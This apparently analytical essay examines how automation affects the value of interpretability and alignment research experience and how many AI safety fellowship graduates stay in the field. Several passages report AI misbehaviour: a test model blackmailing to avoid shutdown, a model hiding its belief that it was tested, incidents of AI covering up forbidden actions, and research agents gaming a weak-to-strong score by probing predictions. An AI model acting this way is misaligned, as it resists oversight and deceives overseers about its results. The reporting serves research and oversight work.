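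The method keeps the sparse autoencoder's central idea of compressing a model's activity into a readable form and then testing whether the original can be rebuilt, but it replaces the fixed list of features with text. It also requires reinforcement learning on large language models, a different engineering skill from training a sparse autoencoder. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the text descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. According to Neuronpedia (2026), a site that hosts interpretability tools, the method also drew on research from outside this lineage.

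Of the 20 authors, Joshua Batson had co-written *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Dan Mossing had worked on the OpenAI project that Cammarata started. Batson, Lindsey and Jeff Wu had all been at Anthropic in January 2025, when they were among Sharkey's co-authors. None of the six people who wrote *Zoom In* is one of the 20. They may not have left the field, since one paper doesn't include a whole team, but their absence shows how much the group working on a method can change in six years. Failures are also missing from author lists, because people whose skills didn't carry over and who gave up stop appearing.

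Researchers didn't drop their older tools at once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes researchers still using features and circuits, among other things to study a test in which a model can resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. They found several features related to desperation that activated on similar text. By tracing each feature's connections, they identified the one that could make the model blackmail when they strengthened it. Tracing connections, a skill that began with image networks, was still useful on a completely different kind of model.

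Newer tools can go out of date even faster. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version of the Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. The lens reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Anthropic had introduced the original only recently, and another group had already improved it once. Ayonrinde led the project as a fellow, so a relative newcomer was able to improve on the specialists' latest tool.

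**A return to neurons.** Skills that a field has abandoned can also become useful again. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to image networks and retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping the size and training data the same. This made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He now believes he and Olah misread the car circuit in 2019, because no later part of the network uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car.

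Cammarata reports a similar result for language models. In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of the directions in which a neuron can respond serve one main function, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how much weak activity researchers count and on what they treat as one function. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and The Information calls the research controversial in the title of its article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

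If Cammarata is right, the ability to study single neurons, which much of the field gave up around 2023, is valuable again, and some of the expertise in sparse autoencoders was a detour. His account also shows a risk in relying on experienced people's taste. One misread example from respected researchers helped convince much of the field. Their experience helped the error spread, though it also helped one of them find it when he went back to check the example years later.

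**Present-day safety work.** The latest change is in the researchers' goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that put its models' internal activity into words, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

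Another reason is that AI systems have begun to cause real incidents, including cyberattacks and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team now helps investigate them. An investigator has to guess why a model acted as it did and then test the guess against the model's internal activity, much as the Circuits researchers did with car detectors. Someone whose main skill is making sparse autoencoders slightly more accurate is less useful for this work.

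## What is that experience worth once AI does much of the research?

Experimental design and research taste seem to stay useful when one kind of AI system replaces another, but they could lose their value if AI systems become better at them than people. Some observers expect this soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures to near-full automation of its AI research by the end of 2027. If Todd is right, ten years of research experience may soon add nothing.

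The opposing claim is that automation makes experienced people more valuable, because someone has to decide what the AI systems work on and whether their results are real. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers. If AI takes over the well-specified problems, people can spend their time on the vague and risky ones that most need human judgement.

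Both claims could be true at different times. Experience could gain value while AI still leaves researchers an essential part of the work, then lose it quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 80 to run experiments and 20 to choose the direction and check the results. If AI takes over the 80 hours, she can oversee five projects in the time one used to take. If the AI's work takes twice as much human time to direct and check, she can oversee only two and a half. If AI then learns to choose and check as well as she does, the projects no longer need her experience.

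### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most detailed estimate. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a six-level scale. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but AI did none of it fully autonomously.

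Claude graded its own contribution, and the tasks came from model development, not just safety work. Saying that Claude leads 26% of tasks also overstates its role if people make the few decisions that determine whether a project succeeds.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

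OpenAI's agents also ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a member of its research staff worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time, not discoveries. An agent that spends a day on a hopeless idea raises the figure as much as one that solves a problem. OpenAI's November figures are better evidence of where people are still needed. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

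METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic, according to the report, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the assessment as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, though he still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later.

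METR also tracks the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

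Work inside companies seems much harder for AI than these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that task lengths projected from benchmark scores, at 80% reliability, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. One reason may be that a computer can check the answers to most benchmark tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress in programming and mathematics, where such checking is easy, and warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

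### TasteVal: experts against models

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests the last two directly. Each of its eight tasks sets a fixed AI research problem, such as choosing pretraining data or making a model resist prompts designed to trick it.

The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, the same one in every attempt, writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the result. The model then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of the processor's time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, to do the same with the same agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of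 their attempts served as the standard for that task.

The main measure compares how much computing each side needs:

Compute multiplier = expert's processor hours to reach a score ÷ model's processor hours to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on the seven tasks it did not refuse. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

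The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' efficiency at reaching a good answer is therefore improving much faster than the quality of their answers.

This is the best evidence that AI can replace human skill in designing experiments, but the result depends on the models having a clear score. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and its definition from two models, which is often the situation in real research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, so a model that had matched the experts now seemed to need about twice their computing time. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favours the experts, who could see their scores.

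People also remained better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In alignment research, failing to repeat experiments could lead someone to report that a new training method reduces deception when the difference is only noise.

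Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to label 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the test gives no reason to think that invention will remain a human advantage. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the test also did not measure how much an expert working with Opus 5.5 would add to Opus 5.5 alone, which is the comparison that matters most for the opposing claim.

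### AI agents doing alignment research

Wen's team had already given AI agents a real alignment problem, how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a weak model stands in for the people and a strong model learns from its often mistaken answers. The aim is to make the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers:

Performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

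A value of 0 means that the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the researchers only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones, but it still leaves little doubt that agents can do this kind of research.

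People kept several parts of the work:

| Stage | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | No part | Picked a problem with one objective score |
| Building the test | No part | Chose the models and data, and removed patterns that gave answers away |
| Finding a method | Proposed ideas, ran and analysed experiments, and shared their findings | Gave each agent a different, vague starting direction |
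| Checking the results | Tested which parts of a method mattered | Disqualified cheating and tried the methods on new data |

The starting directions made a large difference. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 0.7 of the gap, slightly under three times as much as the human researchers. This supports the claim that human direction is valuable, but not that giving it takes long experience. The directions were as simple as suggesting that one agent use interpretability tools and another change how much weight each piece of data received.

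Checking the agents' work was harder. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding problems, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also discovered correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and someone who looked only at the score would have mistaken some of them for progress in alignment.

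Honest results didn't always carry over to new conditions either. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but their second-best method made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that agents may not need taste if they can run huge numbers of cheap experiments, because they may find by trial and error what an experienced researcher would have guessed. This works when a reliable score separates good ideas from bad. Without one, someone has to judge each additional result. Wen's team therefore expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. For now, they say they can understand and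 verify the agents' solutions in far less time than it would take to devise their own.

### Judging work that has no score

Most alignment problems have no score that reliably measures progress. A method that appears to stop a model from deceiving its testers may have made the model honest or only better at hiding deception, and a simple test would give the same result in both cases. Progress in capabilities is easier to check, because a model that solves more programming problems is usually better at programming. Human judgement could therefore stay valuable for longer in alignment than in capabilities work.

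AI seems weak at the work that Wen and colleagues expect to become the bottleneck. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for safety research is better. They had no objective answers, so they used the preferences of experienced safety researchers. The researchers rated proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. *TASTE* included only the 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Other researchers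 agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

In a comment on *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements but the models could not. Before the discussions, the researchers had agreed with each other only 53% of the time. That low agreement weakens both the claim that models have poor taste and the claim that experienced people have good taste. Perhaps the proposals were too similar to rank, or perhaps researchers know less about what makes a good project than employers believe. The test can't show which explanation is right, because it treats the researchers' preference as the correct answer, so a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

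Models are also improving at smaller decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Software may do most of the checking even where people remain responsible for it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week and pass only the 50 or so most urgent to people. Human reviewers therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000 and rely on software to choose it. These monitors look for dangerous actions rather than bad research, but checks on research could develop in the same way. The main obstacle is that researchers who aren't sure a model is honest can't rely on it, or on a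 similar model, to tell them whether an alignment method worked.

### Training a newcomer today

A newcomer who starts training in December 2026 and needs a year or more to become useful will begin contributing in 2028. If Todd's extrapolation is right and AI can also judge the results, her skills will be obsolete by then, and her mentors would have done better to spend their time on their own research.

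How much models will improve during her training depends heavily on the measure. If TasteVal's compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months, models will become 16 times as efficient in a year. If the quality of their final results keeps doubling every 14.6 months, those results will be only 1.8 times as good after a year. The faster trend suggests that nobody should train to design experiments for tasks with a clear score, but under the slower one an experienced researcher would still have several years of useful work.

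Uncertainty about automation doesn't by itself make training a bad investment. Suppose that a newcomer would do three useful years of research from 2028 to 2030 without automation, and that automation will either make her obsolete before she starts or double the value of each of those years. If the chance of obsolescence is 30%, she can expect to produce the equivalent of 4.2 years of research (0.7 × 6). Automation lowers the value of training her only if that chance is above 50%. A yearly discount on later research doesn't change this threshold, but it favours research done now over training.

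As AI makes mentors more productive, they also give up more research to teach. If AI agents double what a mentor can achieve in an hour, each hour of teaching takes the place of twice as much research as before. Programmes could respond by accepting fewer people or choosing those who need less supervision.

Fellowships would also need to teach different things. Many fellows learn by running experiments within a mentor's agenda, which is the part of research AI agents do best. If people come to contribute mainly by directing research and checking results, a fellow should spend more of her time looking for flaws in an agent's results, rerunning its experiments with different data, and building evaluations that agents can't cheat. She may still need to run some experiments herself, since the experts in TasteVal who knew to measure noise had presumably learned it from practice. Automation could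 therefore remove the work that teaches people the judgement they need to direct and check agents.

Some newcomers already do this kind of work. Baig's study and part of Wen's came out of Anthropic's fellowship, so people in training helped build tests of what AI researchers can and cannot do. They worked with experienced co-authors, which suggests that newcomers can be useful while their judgement is still developing if a colleague can correct it.

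Trained researchers have an advantage under either claim, because they can direct and check AI systems now, while a newcomer may finish training too late. If one of them left for other work in 2027, the field would lose judgement that no fellowship starting today could replace in time.

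## How many fellowship graduates stay in safety work?

Fellowships usually report that 75% to 80% of their graduates work in AI safety. That is plausible for the first year or two after a fellowship, but nobody has shown that it holds after five years. Most graduates finished recently, the counts leave out many people, and each programme uses its own definition of safety work.

### MATS's headline figure

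According to MATS's home page in September 2026, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part in the programme since late 2021, and 75% of alumni now work in alignment, transparency and security. An earlier version, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, put the share at 80% when the programme had trained just over 527 people.

The 80% figure dates from 2025 or earlier. In its autumn 2025 call for the ninth cohort, MATS applied it only to alumni who had graduated before 2025, so all of them had had at least about nine months to find a job or leave the field. A few months later, when it had trained 446 fellows, MATS gave "about 80%" for its alumni in general. This broader group seems to include the summer 2025 cohort, in which 75 of 98 researchers went on to the programme's own funded extension. Fellows on an extension are doing safety research,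 but they may not find a job in the field when the funding ends.

The drop from 80% to 75% is hard to interpret. The number of participants grew by 104, from 527 to 631, while the number in safety work grew by only about 51, from about 422 to about 473. Recent graduates may be finding fewer safety jobs, or a new count may have found older alumni who had left safety work. The 631 may also include fellows who were still in the programme and had no job to report. The 80% figure may have been out of date, since it had stayed the same for most of a year while the programme grew.

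MATS doesn't explain on its home page how it classifies jobs or how many alumni it couldn't trace. When a reader asked in 2024 how many alumni worked at the labs, MATS replied that it was researching each person's employer independently, since this is usually public. That method can include people who ignore surveys. But because the programme has added tracks, "working in the field" now covers more kinds of job than it did when nearly every fellow studied alignment.

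### The people who didn't answer

The most detailed breakdown comes from the 2024 survey. In the first half of that year, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were working on. It received 72 answers, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of the respondents, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned). Another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently, bringing the total to 78%, or 56 people.

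Respondents classified themselves, and the two categories don't match safety work exactly. They leave out people in policy or field-building, which makes 78% too low as a measure of safety work. But "independently" can mean a funded full-time project or a few evenings a month. One description MATS quotes as representative is from a postdoctoral researcher who works on other topics and thinks about alignment in their spare time. Without the independent researchers, the share falls to 49%.

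The missing answers matter more than the categories. The share of all alumni in alignment work is:

Overall share = response rate × share among respondents + (1 − response rate) × share among non-respondents

Respondents doing alignment work made up 36% of the graduates surveyed (46% responded, and 78% of those were doing alignment work). The overall share was therefore between 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, and 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%. If half of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, it was 63%. For it to reach 75%, about 72% of them would have had to be, almost as high a share as among respondents.

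### Three later counts

In 2024, 36 fellows took part in a four-month extension that ended in July. They were a select group, since each needed a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan. About five months later, MATS heard from 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job. The retention rate among these 18 was therefore 61%, or 83% if part-time work counts.

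This lower figure reflects people who hadn't yet found a place in safety work more than people who had abandoned it. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were pursuing a PhD. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and done so, although one did take a technical job outside safety at a lab. Some of the three without work may have found safety jobs later, so a count made this early can also understate retention.

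**The 2025 survey.** The write-up of MATS's next survey is inconsistent about employment as well as skills. MATS states in the text that 50% to 80% or more of respondents in each cohort work at an AI safety nonprofit or company, but the table gives 83% to 100%. Weighted by cohort size, the table's figures average 95%.

The same table also places about 81% of respondents at a frontier lab, including everyone in the latest extension group, and lists 94% of that group as working at an AI safety organisation. A member of Anthropic's alignment team could reasonably tick both boxes, but it's hard to believe that four-fifths of respondents worked at frontier labs a year after the extension fellows had found them so hard to enter. Blank answers can't explain the figure, because the analysis counted them as "no". An error in coding the answers seems more likely, and the table can't be used reliably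 to estimate retention until MATS explains it.

Even without the error, the survey would be a poor measure of who stays. Of the 106 people whose answers MATS analyzed, 33 belonged to the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so they were still in the programme or had just finished it. In an overview of its selection data, MATS (2026) advises treating the survey as an upper bound.

The broadest count covers nine fellowships. It is the dataset of 647 people already mentioned, which someone outside the fellowships compiled from LinkedIn profiles in summer 2025. About 80% of the people in it were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. The compiler used AI tools to extract the jobs, then judged by eye, without a formal definition, which ones were safety jobs. He presents the result as a rough indication.

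The profiles cover only an estimated third to half of all alumni, because many people don't list their fellowship. For MATS, he found 218 profiles when the programme reported 446 fellows. A commenter suggested that people who have left AI may drop a fellowship that no longer helps their career, which would make retention look too high. Senior safety researchers may also remove it to avoid unwanted messages, which would have the opposite effect, but the commenter thought this less likely.

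The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship, and 72 of the 647 (11%) did another fellowship after the one that put them in the dataset. The share was 20% for ERA, a research fellowship that seems to lead into others, and 7% for MATS. Someone on a second fellowship is still in safety work, but her funding is temporary.

The 80% is not fully independent confirmation of MATS's own figure at the time, because about a third of the profiles belong to MATS fellows and both counts may miss the same people. The dataset also includes policy and journalism programmes, whose graduates work in a different job market from alignment researchers.

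The calculation used for the 2024 survey shows how much the missing people could change each result:

| Count | People traced | Share of them in safety work | If everyone else had left | If everyone else had stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% (alignment research only) | 36% | 90% |
| MATS extension, late 2024 | 18 of 36 | 61% (full-time) | 31% | 81% |
| Nine fellowships, 2025 | 647, if that is half of all alumni | 80% | 40% | 90% |
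| Nine fellowships, 2025 | 647, if that is a third of all alumni | 80% | 27% | 93% |

MATS has the names of the roughly 85 people who didn't answer in 2024, and finding them would narrow the first of these ranges a great deal. Another survey of alumni who are willing to respond would hardly narrow the ranges.

### How many went into capabilities work?

MATS first reported that 7% of respondents to its 2024 survey were working on AI capabilities, then corrected the figure to 1.4%. It had listed five people as working on capabilities, but two of them hadn't completed the programme before winter 2023–24, so they were outside the survey's scope. Another two had answered in September 2024, too late to be in the data behind the statistics, which left one person out of 72.

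Including the two late answers would raise the figure to 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS calls this misrepresentative because several other alumni also answered late. The objection is fair, since adding only the late respondents who worked on capabilities would inflate the capabilities share. But the 1.4% is no more reliable, because it is based on one person, and a second would double it.

The count also depends on how alumni label their own work. The three people who chose "capabilities" described different kinds of jobs. One was on the "Pretraining team at Anthropic", which is plainly capabilities work. Another wrote "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which is mixed work under the definitions used here. The third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, which many people would count as safety work. Other alumni with similar jobs may have chosen "alignment",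 and MATS notes that some members of the labs' safety teams chose both labels.

Counts that don't rely on survey responses show more capabilities work. The compiler of the nine-fellowship dataset estimated that 4.5% of the people in it, around 30, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of them may not work on capabilities, since labs also employ lawyers and recruiters. The estimate also misses capabilities work at other companies. MATS's longitudinal career data show about eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 75% to 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio implies 9% to 10% work on capabilities.

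| Source of the count | Safety roles per capabilities role |
|---|---|
| 2024 survey, as corrected | 56 |
| Nine-fellowship dataset, counting all non-safety jobs at frontier labs | 18 |
| MATS's longitudinal career data | 8 |

Part of the difference may be real, because the labs have hired heavily since early 2024 and graduates have had longer to move. Part probably comes from who replies, since alumni who work on capabilities may not want to report it to a safety programme. A range of 4% to 10% is more believable than 1.4%. The upper end would be about 60 of MATS's 631 participants.

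### Finding a job and keeping it

Some programmes report placement (how many graduates found a safety job) rather than retention (how many stayed in safety work). The two are easy to confuse, as the claims for the Astra Fellowship show. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the call for the cohort that began in September 2026, states that over 80% of the first cohort are "now working full-time in AI safety roles". *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead states that 80% "landed" such roles after the programme.

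Constellation scheduled the first cohort for January to April 2024. If "now" is accurate, more than four-fifths of the group were in safety work over two years later, which would be the best evidence of retention from any fellowship. About 9% would have left each year, or fewer if some of the remaining fifth never found a safety job. If "landed" is accurate, the figure also includes anyone who joined a safety team in 2024 and moved to pretraining in 2025. Constellation doesn't give the size of the cohort or explain how it checked.

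Anthropic's figures for its own fellowship have a similar problem. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. In one job advertisement, Anthropic instead said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, and in another it put that share at 25% to 50%. These figures can all be true, since some people decline offers and the advertisements may cover different cohorts.

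The 35% counts only fellows who joined Anthropic, so it is a minimum for the share who went on to safety jobs. Anthropic says it has supported many more fellows in joining other organisations but gives no number. The figure also covers only the job people took when they joined. Two of the three MATS alumni who reported capabilities work in 2024 were involved in pretraining at Anthropic, so knowing who joined the company isn't enough to tell who still works on safety there.

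### Graduates who would have joined anyway

A programme can have a high retention rate without adding people to the field, because many applicants already intend to work on AI safety and some would have found a job without a fellowship. The clearest attempt to separate those people from the ones a programme added is an assessment of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which newcomers work in teams for some weeks under a research mentor. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy.

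Arb looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp but published something afterwards, not counting their camp project and its follow-ups. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might have moved into safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101.

Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of them, about a tenth, answered. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17% of those who answered, but only 1.6% of all 249 participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else. Arb gave most weight to the 7.9% estimate and concluded, with 70% confidence, that 5% to 10% of participants become safety researchers who otherwise would not have. At the camp's proposed budgets, Arb's middle estimates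 of the cost per additional researcher were $12,000 to $30,000.

In the same survey, 17 of the 24 respondents (71%) were working on AI safety or had a side project in it. That is close to the fellowships' retention rates, even though the camp changed the careers of perhaps one participant in twelve. AI Safety Camp is shorter than MATS and takes people at an earlier stage, so its 5% to 10% figure can't be applied to other programmes. Arb's method is also rough, because it misses people who became engineers or policy staff and published nothing. One of the alumni who credited the camp with their move into safety also co-founded Arb.

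MATS has no comparable estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of its participants would be working in safety today without the programme. With 75% working there now, MATS would have added 15 percentage points, or about 95 people out of 631, rather than all 473 who now work in safety. It could still have made the others better researchers or brought them into the field sooner. One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and were unsure whether this was a good thing.

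### From a snapshot to a retention curve

A snapshot gives the share of all graduates, old and new, who are in safety work on one date. A retention curve gives the share of a group still in safety work one year after graduating, two years after, and so on. The value of trained researchers as an asset depends on how long they stay, which the curve shows. For a young and growing programme, the snapshot can differ widely from the curve.

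MATS started in late 2021, so only its small pilot is now reaching the five-year mark. About 185 of its 631 participants joined after the count of 446, and only about 157 were in the first four programmes, whose graduates finished three or more years ago.

MATS's 75% is compatible with very different rates of long-term retention. Suppose a fellowship trains 20 people in its first year, then 40, 80 and 160. All of them start in safety work, and 15% of those still in it leave every year. One year after the last cohort graduates, 76% of all graduates are still in safety work, but only 44% of each cohort will still be there five years after graduating. If instead 24% of graduates never find a safety job and everyone who finds one keeps it, both figures are 76%.

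Medical researchers face the same problem when they study survival among patients who joined a trial at different times. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies together the shares who stay in each year:

Retention after t years = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here n₁ is the number of people in safety work at the start of the first year whose careers someone has followed through that year, and d₁ is the number of them who left during it. The other terms do the same for later years. Recent graduates count for the years they have completed and then drop out of the calculation without counting as leavers. With invented numbers for 300 graduates, it works like this:

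| Year after the fellowship | In safety work and followed | Left during the year | Share who stayed | Retention at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 60 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 140 | 14 | 90% | 72% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 90% | 65% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 80% | 52% |

In this example 84 people have left, so a snapshot would show 72% still in safety work, compared with 52% on the four-year curve. The last row depends on only 20 people, and two fewer departures would raise the four-year figure to 58%. The method also relies on new cohorts behaving like old ones, which is doubtful when the number of jobs, the pay and AI systems are changing so quickly. A careful study would therefore also show each cohort separately.

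Such a study needs a list of everyone who started the programme, including those who dropped out or stopped answering emails. It also needs the dates of each job and a description of the work. Job titles aren't enough, since labs use "member of technical staff" for people who do very different things. MATS lists one of its alumni at Anthropic under this title and adds that he works mainly on safety and alignment. Publications and colleagues can often settle such cases. Two people should classify every job independently under written rules, with a separate category for mixed work. They should also publish how often they disagreed.

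The records also have to allow for careers with gaps and changes of direction. Thomas Larsen, who joined MATS in summer 2022, went on to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left to found an advocacy organisation, and now works at the AI Futures Project, a research group, all without leaving safety work. Other people leave safety work and come back, and the basic formula would count them as permanently lost unless the study also recorded returns.

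Technical fields normally lose some of the people trained in them. In Deming and Noray's data, fewer than half of computer science and engineering graduates worked in those fields at age 50. Fellows have chosen their field more deliberately than most college graduates, but a fellowship with 75% of its fellows in safety work after ten years would still have unusually high retention.

MATS could measure the programme's own effect by following unsuccessful applicants in the same way. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS made around 120 offers and put another 63 or so applicants on a waiting list. The waitlisted applicants who never got a place were nearly chosen, so their careers would give a reasonable idea of what fellows would have done without the programme. They were probably slightly weaker candidates on average, and some will join other fellowships, but the comparison would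 be far better than asking graduates to imagine their careers without MATS.

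## Where did members of the AI companies' safety teams go?

Many trained alignment researchers work on the safety teams of frontier labs, and since 2024 news reports have described departures from these teams as an exodus. These departures include people who took their research to another lab or a nonprofit, people who founded or joined startups, and people who kept their employer but stopped working on safety. No lab appears to publish where its former safety staff work now, so the best evidence comes from tracking individuals by name. Of 13 leavers whose later job is known, seven still do safety work. The next job of another 13 is unknown.

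### OpenAI's early alignment team

In 2022, people in the field disagreed about how much safety talent OpenAI had lost since some of its staff left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Apart from its interpretability researchers, OpenAI's main alignment group at the time of the split was the seven-person Reflection team. Four of the seven still worked at OpenAI in 2022, and none worked at Anthropic.

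Others answered with a list of more than a dozen people who had left, including the Reflection team's leader, two vice-presidents who had overseen safety research or helped direct it, the policy director, and Chris Olah, the head of interpretability. Most had gone to Anthropic. The list also had gaps. Its compiler relied partly on LinkedIn and did not systematically count new hires. OpenAI had since recruited several people who cared about alignment, including Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the policy team.

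Both sides had their facts right, but one counted the members of a team and the other counted people who cared about safety, whatever their job. The longer list included Tom Brown, for example, who had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3. That was capabilities work, so his departure didn't reduce the number of people working on safety. When Olah left, OpenAI lost the head of a research area, but the field lost little because he continued the same research at Anthropic. The shorter count has a different weakness, since it counts a team's leader and its newest member equally.

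### The departures of 2024

Leike later led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's task was to find ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work (*Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman, 2024). Only about 16 were left by August, after a few months of departures. Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

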